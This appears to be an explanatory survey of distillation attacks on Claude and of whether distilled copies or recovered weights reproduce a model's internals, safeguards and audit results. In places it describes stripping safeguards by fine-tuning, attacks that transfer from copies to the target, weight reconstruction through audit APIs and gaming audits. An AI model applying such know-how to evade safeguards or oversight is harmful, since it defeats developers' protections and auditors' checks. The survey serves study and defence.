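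Anthropic made a larger allegation against the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter as calling the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Its figures for the four campaigns are:

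| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

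For the February cases, Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from network addresses, account metadata and other technical evidence, in some cases with support from industry partners. It did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also says it detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

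These campaigns seem to have aimed more at gaining useful abilities than at matching Claude closely. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards for training another model. That model would learn from grades on its own answers, without having to reproduce Claude's wording. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. A full solution to a mathematics problem may give a student model hundreds of tokens to learn from, whereas a short answer gives it only a few. The number of exchanges doesn't show how closely the resulting models match Claude, and Anthropic's February report gives no measurement of this.

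Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The experiment with the medical model supports this concern, but it doesn't show whether the accused companies' models lost those safeguards.

Other US companies have made similar accusations. In January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's data without permission, according to Music Business Worldwide. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) cites an NBC News report in which Google said that attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini.

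Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang cite a Reuters report on the letter and quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that distillation is a widely used compression technique and that the allegations were meant to hold back China's technology. He gave his opinion as an outside expert, not on behalf of Alibaba or the Chinese government. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, since AI companies routinely distil their own models, but objects to competitors distilling a company's models without permission.

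### Anthropic's claimed reduction

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Anthropic also alleged that the Chinese company Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

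Anthropic concentrates on protecting the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which it considers the most valuable material for training a student model. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and penalises persistent abusers with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic says the classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

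Those errors affect ordinary customers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, even when the customer was legitimate and received no answer. Several developers also had to change their software to comply with the new restrictions.

Clubic adds that the evidence for the reduction comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques. The percentage also doesn't measure how much worse the resulting student models are. A distiller who can no longer get the reasoning can still train on the final answers, which Claude has to show every customer.

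## Why a copy with the same outputs has different internal representations

A student can give its teacher's answers while computing them differently, so its representations (the internal activations it computes for an input) may not match the teacher's. For example, take a teacher that computes the absolute value of a number x with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

One student has a single ReLU unit and a bypass that carries x straight to the output, and it computes 2·ReLU(x) − x. Another student returns x.

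| Input | Teacher's units | Teacher's output | Bypass student's unit and bypass | Bypass student's output | Simple student's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 and 3 | 3 | 0 and −3 | 3 | −3 |

The bypass student is functionally equivalent to the teacher, but it has no unit that switches on for negative numbers. The simple student agrees with the teacher only when x is zero or positive. Someone who tests only those inputs will measure perfect fidelity for both students and can't tell which one matches the teacher on every input. Similarly, a distilled language model may match its teacher on the tested prompts but differ on others, and nobody can test every prompt.

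### What equal outputs determine

The final hidden states of a perfect copy of a language model can differ from the original's only in limited ways. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies models that compute the logit of each output y for an input x as f(x)·g(y) and then apply a softmax. In a language model, f(x) is the final hidden state for prompt x, and g(y) is the row of the output projection matrix W for token y. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both have this form. The paper proves that if two such models have the same hidden dimension h and give the same probabilities on every prompt, then their final hidden states f and f′ satisfy f′(x) = A·f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all prompts.

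The proof compares the probabilities of two tokens, a and b. Dividing one by the other cancels the sum in the softmax, so equal probabilities imply

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

With h pairs of tokens, these differences form the columns of two h × h matrices, L′ and L, and the equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, multiplying by the inverse of L′ᵀ gives f′(x) as a fixed matrix times f(x).

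The theorem therefore holds only if the differences between token rows span all h dimensions. This takes at least h + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. The unknown matrix A corresponds to the matrix G that the last-layer attack can't remove, so a perfect copy would reveal the final hidden states about as well as that attack does.

The result doesn't cover the layers before the final hidden state, which can differ between the two models even in number and design. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes the identifiability of intermediate representations as an open problem. Konda's theorem for attention stacks covers some inner weights, but only when both networks have the same restricted architecture and exactly equal outputs.

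### When outputs are only nearly equal

Distillation doesn't make a student's outputs exactly equal to the teacher's. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their final hidden states are far from linearly related.

A version of their construction with four tokens and h = 2 shows how. Every token's row of W has length ρ and points in one of four directions:

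| Token | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | East | East |
| B | North | West |
| C | West | North |
| D | South | South |

There are four types of prompt, one for each token. A prompt's hidden state has length 1 and points in the same direction as the token that should come next. For a prompt that should produce A, the logits of the four tokens are (ρ, 0, −ρ, 0) in model 1 and (ρ, −ρ, 0, 0) in model 2. Both models give A the same probability and disagree only about B and C. Increasing ρ makes those two tokens so unlikely that the disagreement hardly affects the divergence:

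| ρ | Probability of the correct token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.999999996 | 0.00000004 |

The hidden states stay the same throughout, and no linear map takes model 1's states to model 2's. In model 1, the states for A and C point in opposite directions. A linear map would keep them opposite, but in model 2 they are at right angles.

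Nielsen and colleagues tested this numerically and measured the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if two sets of vectors are invertible linear transformations of each other and 0 if they have no linear relation. As ρ grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean correlation never rose above 0.001.

Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar rearrangement. In one training run, the hidden states for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships; in another, between those for automobiles and horses. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was 1.13, so their outputs were not nearly identical, and the example shows only that equally good classifiers can differ internally. Their final hidden states were also limited to two dimensions, far fewer than a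 language model has.

The construction works because the KL divergence weights each token by its probability and almost ignores large differences between unlikely tokens. In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, instead compared the logits directly, after subtracting each model's average logit. The squared logit distance, d², is the sum of the squared differences, averaged over inputs. In the four-token example it equals 2ρ², so it rises from 2 to 800 as ρ goes from 1 to 20. They proved that

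mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(h·μ)

where μ is the variance of the teacher's logits in the weakest of their h directions. A small enough logit distance therefore guarantees similar final hidden states.

The KL divergence bounds the squared logit distance, d², only if neither model ever assigns any token a probability below some value τ. Then d² is at most 4·(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00001, so the multiplier is at least 53 million. Even a divergence of one millionth would allow a squared logit distance of 53.

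### Distilled students and their teachers

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by distilling classifiers with different losses:

| Dataset | What the student's training minimised | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
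| CIFAR-100 photographs | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |

A third dataset contained bird pictures, each labelled with a class and an attribute such as crest colour. The researchers trained the teacher to encode both, then tested whether a linear classifier could predict the attribute from each network's final hidden states. The classifier did only slightly better than the 3% expected from guessing when it used the KL students' hidden states, although these students predicted the bird's class at least as well as the teacher did. For students trained on the absolute differences between logits, the classifier's accuracy was within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher.

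The loss may not explain the whole difference. On the synthetic points and the birds, students trained on logits were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence than students trained to minimise KL divergence. So the KL students could have matched the teacher more closely, and better training might have improved their representations too. All these networks were classifiers with a hidden dimension of 50 or less, so the experiments don't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

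The results suggest that the teacher's interface affects how much of its final representation a student acquires. Training on sampled text amounts to minimising the KL divergence, which gives the weakest guarantee that the student's representation resembles the teacher's. An attacker with full logits can instead train the student to minimise the distance between its logits and the teacher's.

### Different circuits for the same task

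The inner layers can vary more, because training can end with any weights that produce good outputs. Which weights it ends with depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and its training data.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which means returning to 0 after 58, much as a clock returns to 1 after 12. The networks usually arranged the numbers in circles, but then used different methods to add them. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, the two main methods would compute 10 + 3 = 1 as follows:

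- The clock method adds the angles. The numbers 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees, which makes 390 degrees, the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network does this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points.
- The pizza method takes the point halfway between 10 and 3, which lies at 15 degrees, and doubles its angle to get 30. The numbers 9 and 4 also add up to 1. Their midpoint lies at 195 degrees, and doubling this gives 390 degrees, or 30 again. Midpoints for the same sum always lie on one line through the centre, like two opposite slices of a pizza. The network needs only absolute values for this, which ReLU units can easily compute.

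The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

A standard transformer learned the clock method, while one with constant attention learned the pizza method from the same task. Small changes to the settings or starting weights could also change which method a network learned. The two networks give the same answers but different logits, because the pizza method's logits shrink as the two inputs move apart on the circle. An attacker can therefore tell which method the target uses from its logits, but not from its answers alone.

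*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both methods as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, groups of units respond to regularly spaced numbers, and the network combines their responses to find the answer. If this description is right, two networks can share a general procedure even when their individual units and weights differ.

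Gaps in the training data can cause these differences. The simple student, for example, would never need a unit for negative numbers if all its examples were positive. Differences can also arise when the training data is complete. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every pixel. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. Another was trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

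The trained and evolved networks drew the same image, but their hidden units computed very different patterns. Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network's representation as fractured, meaning separate groups of units handle the same concept, and entangled, meaning features that should be independent affect one another. Changing weights in the evolved network gave much better control over features of the picture than changing them in the trained one. They hypothesize that large language models have the same problem, but they tested only networks that draw one image.

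### How researchers measure similarity

Whether two networks count as similar depends on the measure. The simplest is the share of variation in one network's activations that linear regression can predict from the other's. In the four-token example, the best linear map between the models' hidden states explains half of this variation.

Regression can also give a perfect score to networks with different units. The bypass student has no unit that computes ReLU(−x), but ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − x, so its unit and bypass together predict both of the teacher's units exactly. With more activations than test inputs, regression can fit random numbers perfectly, so researchers need to check its predictions on new inputs.

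Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Let X and Y contain the networks' activations, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or scaling them all equally doesn't change it, but stretching a single direction does. For the teacher and the bypass student, with inputs of −1, 0 and 1, CKA is about 0.96, although regression gives a perfect score.

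CKA can miss a difference in a direction where the activations vary little. Suppose two networks share a direction with variance 100, and each also has an unrelated direction with variance 1. Their CKA score is 0.9999, but their mean canonical correlation is 0.5 because it counts both directions equally. If the smaller direction determines whether a model refuses a request, CKA would miss an important difference. But in another network the smaller direction might be noise, and then the canonical correlation would be misleading. Nielsen and colleagues call it an open question which measure is best.

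Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other with a simple trained layer, then measure the combined network's accuracy. Good accuracy shows that the early layers supply what the task needs, but the trained layer may have corrected differences between the networks. The test also misses information the task doesn't require, such as a bird's crest colour when the task is to name the class.

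### Evidence that models converge

Large networks may be more alike than these small examples suggest. Roeder and colleagues found that the representations of separately trained models came closer to being linearly related with more data, larger networks and longer training. In synthetic experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, wider networks also had more similar outputs and representations.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a much broader form of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as networks grow and improve, their representations approach "a shared statistical model of reality", even if some learn from text and others from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains their test, which checks whether two models place the same items close together. For example, a language model might place the words "cat" and "dog" near each other,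 and an image model might do the same with photographs of the animals.

Part of the measured similarity may be due to chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises an argument from Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that as models grow, more random correlations between them are possible, which can look like convergence. Uncorrected CKA has this problem. With 1,000 inputs, two independent sets of random activations score about 0.06 if each has 64 dimensions, but about 0.80 if each has 4,096.

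Researchers also disagree about what genuine similarity would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data but rejects the claim that they converge on an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that correlations alone can't establish what a representation is about, and recommends studying how a network uses the representation in a task.

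Even strong convergence between models' internal representations would be limited evidence about a particular copy. Models that learn from similar data may represent the relationship between cats and dogs in similar ways because that relationship is present in the data. This similarity doesn't show whether a student has also acquired an unusual trait that its teacher picked up in later training.

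### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In work published in 2026, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student sometimes acquired the preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with an open Qwen model.

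Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by assuming that teacher and student start from the same weights. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, both initially 0. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its liking for cats depends on a. The teacher's training raises a to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained only to match the teacher's numbers, which requires a + b = 1. Gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student therefore has half of the teacher's liking for cats, although it was never trained on that liking. In a model whose liking for cats depended on −a, the same training would have produced a dislike.

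Let Δ be the teacher's weights minus the student's, and suppose it is small. Let J be the matrix of each training output's sensitivity to each weight. The outputs differ by about JΔ, so a gradient step on the squared error changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights along Δ, whatever the training data are about.

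*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that the effect requires shared starting weights. The most systematic test contradicts this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number sequences under many combinations of teacher, student and training settings. They counted how often a student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control student, whose numbers came from a model without the preference:

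| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

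Shared weights make the effect much stronger, but they aren't necessary, since every row contains far more successes than chance would produce. The gains include only the students that beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that made the students worse at ordinary text.

Some of the signal was visible in how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. In three Pythia models, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A student doesn't need the teacher's weights to learn such frequencies, which may partly explain why the effect transfers between models.

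They also trained students on a teacher's token probabilities. With this richer signal, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage. The effect fell sharply when they limited the training to each position's most likely tokens and left out animal names. Much of the effect therefore seems to be ordinary learning from the probabilities of animal words. Subliminal learning also occurred when they trained all of a student's weights, which contradicts the claim that it is an artefact of low-rank adaptation.

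A shared trait is weak evidence that two models have the same internals, because a student can acquire the trait from a teacher with a different architecture, whose weights don't correspond directly to the student's.

### Can imitation recover the weights?

A student of the right size could in principle learn the teacher's weights, apart from weight symmetries, but training usually gets stuck before reaching them. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) trained 20 students with four hidden units each to imitate a teacher that also had four, and none matched it exactly.

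Their solution is to train students that are too large. Wider students can reach nearly zero error much more easily, and an exact match forces them to represent every teacher unit. Suppose the teacher has a unit that contributes 3·σ(2x + 1), where σ is the activation function. A wide student might compute

σ(2x + 1) + 2·σ(2x + 1) + 5·σ(x − 4) − 5·σ(x − 4)

This is the same function, with the teacher's unit split in two and an extra pair that cancels out. Another student will probably have a different extra pair, but it must also contain σ(2x + 1). The attack looks for the units that recur:

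1. Train students of increasing width to find one that can match the teacher almost exactly.
2. Train several students of that width from different starting weights.
3. Group hidden units with similar incoming weights. Keep the groups that appear across many students, and merge each into a single unit.
4. Use the recovered layer's outputs as inputs for the next layer, and repeat. At the end, fine-tune all the weights together.

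With ReLU and GELU, a student can also use a unit with negated weights and correct the difference with a linear term, as the bypass student does. Martinelli and colleagues add a linear correction to the recovered layer to handle these cases.

With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 of 150 synthetic networks. It also worked on classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 units. In 10 of 15 tests, the recovered layer had at most 10% too many units, but for a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 it had 92% too many. The largest deep example had three hidden layers of 30 units, and its copy had four extra units in the third. The attacker needs the classifier's numerical outputs but may not need its training data, since pictures of clothing worked about as well as handwritten digits for copying a digit classifier.

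Imitation can therefore recover weights if the student's outputs match the teacher's almost exactly, far more closely than in ordinary distillation. Deeper layers need an especially close match, because their units line up with the teacher's only at extremely low error. Martinelli and colleagues' method therefore recovers one layer at a time and trains a new set of students for each. To apply it to a language model, an attacker would have to train many students wider than the target and bring each almost to zero error. Martinelli and colleagues already found that the method needed too much computation for larger networks, and it doesn't cover attention or residual connections.

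## What recovered weights would give that a copy does not

The internal differences between a student and its teacher matter more for some uses of the student than for others. The table compares three things an outsider might have: the output projection matrix W (up to the unknown matrix G), a distilled copy, and a complete set of weights that equals the target's apart from weight symmetries. No published attack has recovered a complete set for a production language model, so the last column is hypothetical.

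| Use | W only | Distilled copy | Full weights, up to symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the target | No | No, only the copy | Yes |
| Match it on untested inputs | No | Not reliably | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Compute its gradients | Only from the logits back to the final hidden state, up to G | No, only the copy's | Yes |
| Fine-tune it or remove its safeguards | No | No, only the copy's | Yes |
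| Study its internal features | Final hidden states, up to G | No, only the copy's | Yes, in different coordinates |
| Show that it produced a given set of logprobs | Yes, but others can forge the evidence | Not reliably | Yes |

### Running and changing the model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two other things that someone with a model's weights needs to use it. These are the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Distilling a model also avoids most of the training cost, but produces a different model.

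A copy can match the target's outputs closely and still have very different gradients. If the target computes x² and the copy computes x² + 0.01·sin(1000x), their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by as much as 10. An outsider can estimate the target's gradients from many queries, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this an inefficient version of what anyone with the weights could calculate exactly.

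Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it for harmful uses. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. Running the model privately also avoids the provider's monitoring. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, but the provider can then refuse harmful training data.

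A distiller can fine-tune the student in the same way, and a student trained only on harmless answers may have few safeguards to remove, as the experiment with the medical model showed. But the student may lack abilities that the target has. Developers try to suppress harmful abilities through training, and Casper and colleagues warn that these can return when someone fine-tunes the model on new examples. A student has little opportunity to learn an ability that the target never displays in its answers. Subliminal learning can pass on some traits through unrelated text, such as a preference for an animal, but a technical skill is much more complex.

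### Which uses survive the symmetries

Equivalent weights give the same outputs, but they don't always respond to training in the same way. Suppose two people hold equivalent versions of the model y = a·b·x, one with a = 2 and b = 3, the other with a = 1 and b = 6. Both want the output at x = 1 to be 7 instead of 6. With a step size of 0.01, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives:

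| Weights before | Weights after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2.03 and 3.02 | 6 | 6.13 |
| 1 and 6 | 1.06 and 6.01 | 6 | 6.37 |

Both models move towards 7, at different speeds, and a different step size can largely make up for this.

Rotating the hidden state has less effect. Apart from the learned gains in the normalisation steps, each step of plain gradient descent on the rotated model is a rotated version of the same step on the original, so the two models' outputs stay equal throughout training. Developers usually train language models with methods such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately. Under these methods the two models would gradually diverge, but there is no reason to expect one to learn much better than the other.

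Findings about internal features are more sensitive to rotation, because some of them refer to particular entries of the hidden state. Suppose a model has two hidden dimensions, and its hidden state shifts by (1, 0) when a text is in French instead of English. In a version of the model rotated by 45 degrees, the state shifts by (0.71, 0.71), so the original finding that only the first entry changes no longer holds.

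A linear classifier could still detect French equally well in the original model and the rotated copy, because the information lies along a single direction in each. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so two features that point in similar directions still do, and the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the model misbehave stays the same size. But if a developer published the original model's direction for French, someone with the rotated copy couldn't use it until they had worked out the rotation.

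Findings about single units inside a feed-forward layer carry over more easily from the recovered weights to the target. The symmetries there mostly reorder or rescale the units, so a unit that responds to French still exists, though its number may differ. Attention patterns don't change, because the symmetries leave every attention score the same. A distilled copy comes with no rule for translating findings about it into findings about the target, which may have no corresponding unit or attention head.

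### What the last layer reveals

W can be used to work out a model's width (its hidden dimension) and whether it uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The width gives some indication of the model's size. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

A model's logits always lie in the subspace that W determines, so a change in the subspace shows that the provider has changed W. Finlayson and colleagues suggest these interpretations:

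| What a customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
| Different logits, same subspace | The provider changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned other layers |
| Subspace differs by a low-rank change | LoRA update that includes W |
| Subspace differs more widely | Full fine-tuning |

They left detecting LoRA updates to future work because they had no efficient algorithm for it. A customer would also need to know how much the logits normally vary.

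The subspace can also identify the model behind an output. In the toy model with four tokens, the third logit is always the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference, so the model could produce the logits (4, 3, 7, 1) but not (4, 3, 6, 1). Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M. The output lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in the subspaces of adjacent checkpoints or similar models.

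A customer could use recovered weights to catch a provider who sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A hidden prompt wouldn't disguise the model, because it doesn't change W, but slight fine-tuning might.

W also reveals tokens that a model can never rank first. If a fifth token in the toy model had the row (0.5, 0.5), its logit would always be the average of the first two tokens' logits, so it could never exceed both. The attacker doesn't need to know G to find such tokens, because a row that is the average of two others in W is also their average in W·G.

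An attacker who has W·G can compute the final hidden states up to G, and these states contain information about more than the next token. *What do your logits know?* compared the top two logits calculated at every layer with an equal number of top logits from the final layer alone (66 to 82, since the models had 33 to 41 layers). Both sets predicted attributes of the model's input about equally well. The final logits can therefore reveal much of what a model retains about its input, but they don't show how its layers use that information.

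### Proving where an output came from

The subspace is weak evidence if someone has a reason to lie, because anyone who has measured it can invent logits in it. A student that uses W·G as its last matrix would also produce logits in the target's subspace, although all its other layers are different.

The ellipsoid on which a normalised model's logits lie is much harder to imitate. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues tested whether it could identify the model that produced an output, using OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, so that the subspaces could no longer identify the source. The true source was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude, and the method even distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the previous checkpoint.

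They compare the ellipsoid to the secret key in a message authentication code, which lets two parties who share a key check that a message is genuine. Suppose a user sues over a harmful answer and the provider denies having produced it. Under their proposal, a trusted third party could check the logprobs and say who is probably right.

The check has several weaknesses:

- It requires logprobs, which many providers no longer return.
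- Someone could record genuine outputs and arrange them into a text the model never wrote. Finlayson and colleagues suggest keeping a database of all outputs, which would be costly, or checking whether each output is consistent with the text before it.
- Any change to the relevant weights or to the logprobs can destroy the match.
- Everyone who holds the key can forge the evidence. This includes the third party and anyone with the full weights, since rotating the hidden state leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.

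If thieves ran stolen weights as a public service, a match could show that they were using the provider's model, but only if the service returned full logprobs and the thieves hadn't fine-tuned the last layer.

### Learning about the target from a copy

Attackers can use a copy's gradients to look for inputs that make the copy fail, then try those inputs on the target. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way, using openly available models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 date from 2023, so the result shows that attacks can transfer between language models, but not how often they would work on current ones.

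A copy can help an attacker find attacks on the target even if the two models don't closely resemble each other, because the attacker can check each attack by querying the target. Failing to find an attack on the copy is much less informative, because the target may have weaknesses the copy lacks. An attack that works on the copy may also fail on the target. The student of the medical model, for example, answered harmful requests far more readily than its teacher, so many attacks on the student would probably fail on the teacher.

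Findings about internal features are harder to check, since queries don't show the target's activations. Someone who studied only the KL-trained students of Nielsen and colleagues' bird classifier would have wrongly concluded that the teacher didn't represent crest colour. The students trained on logits kept much more of this information, so a finding about a copy is more likely to hold for the target if the copy was trained on full logits.

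A finding about a copy can still suggest a test to run on the target. For example, a researcher who found the pizza method of modular addition in a copy could check whether the target's logits also shrink as the two inputs move apart on the circle. If they did, that wouldn't show that the rest of the mechanism is the same. Evidence from bird classifiers and modular addition also may not apply to large language models.

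### What this means for safety audits

An external auditor with query access faces the same problem as an outsider with a copy. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations.
- White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning.
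- Outside-the-box access covers information about development and deployment, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

One objection to black-box audits is that queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

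Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. An auditor who can see the model's activations can test whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative from liberal users. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers in this way. The researchers add that such methods are still imperfect.

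This test would be misleading on a distilled copy, because the student might have lost the information about users' politics, just as the bird classifiers lost crest colour. An auditor can use white-box tools on a copy to find possible failures and then check for them in the target, but finding none in the copy doesn't show that the target has none. Fine-tuning a copy can't replace fine-tuning the target either, because the copy may lack abilities that are dormant in the target.

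With the full weights, an auditor could run all these white-box tests, even without the developer's help. The weights wouldn't provide outside-the-box access, so the auditor still couldn't inspect the training data or trace a fault to a decision made during development. The weights also don't include the hidden prompts and filters that providers may add to a deployed model, so an audit of the weights alone could overstate or understate the risk to an ordinary customer.

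*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box query access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the method works for any kind of model, and it avoids some of the risks of stronger access. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, since the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. The results reflect what customers see only if customers get the same model as the auditor. If the API returned enough logprobs, the auditor could look for differences by comparing the subspaces of the auditor's service and the customers' service.

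Developers can give auditors white-box access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an API that runs the auditor's programs on the model, which the auditor could first develop on a mock version. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws could discourage leaks.

Audit APIs could themselves expose a model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a few of the weights is probably safe, but that sharing the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. An audit API that let users query a single attention head or feed-forward layer would provide the block-level access that the 2026 component attacks require. The developer would then have to limit the number or precision of these queries, which could also limit the audit.

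### Stealing the weight file

An intruder who copies the weight file gets the developer's exact weights in their original coordinates without solving any equations, so even published findings about single entries of the hidden state apply. The file also contains weights that have no effect on the current outputs, and nobody could recover those from queries. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND describes at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

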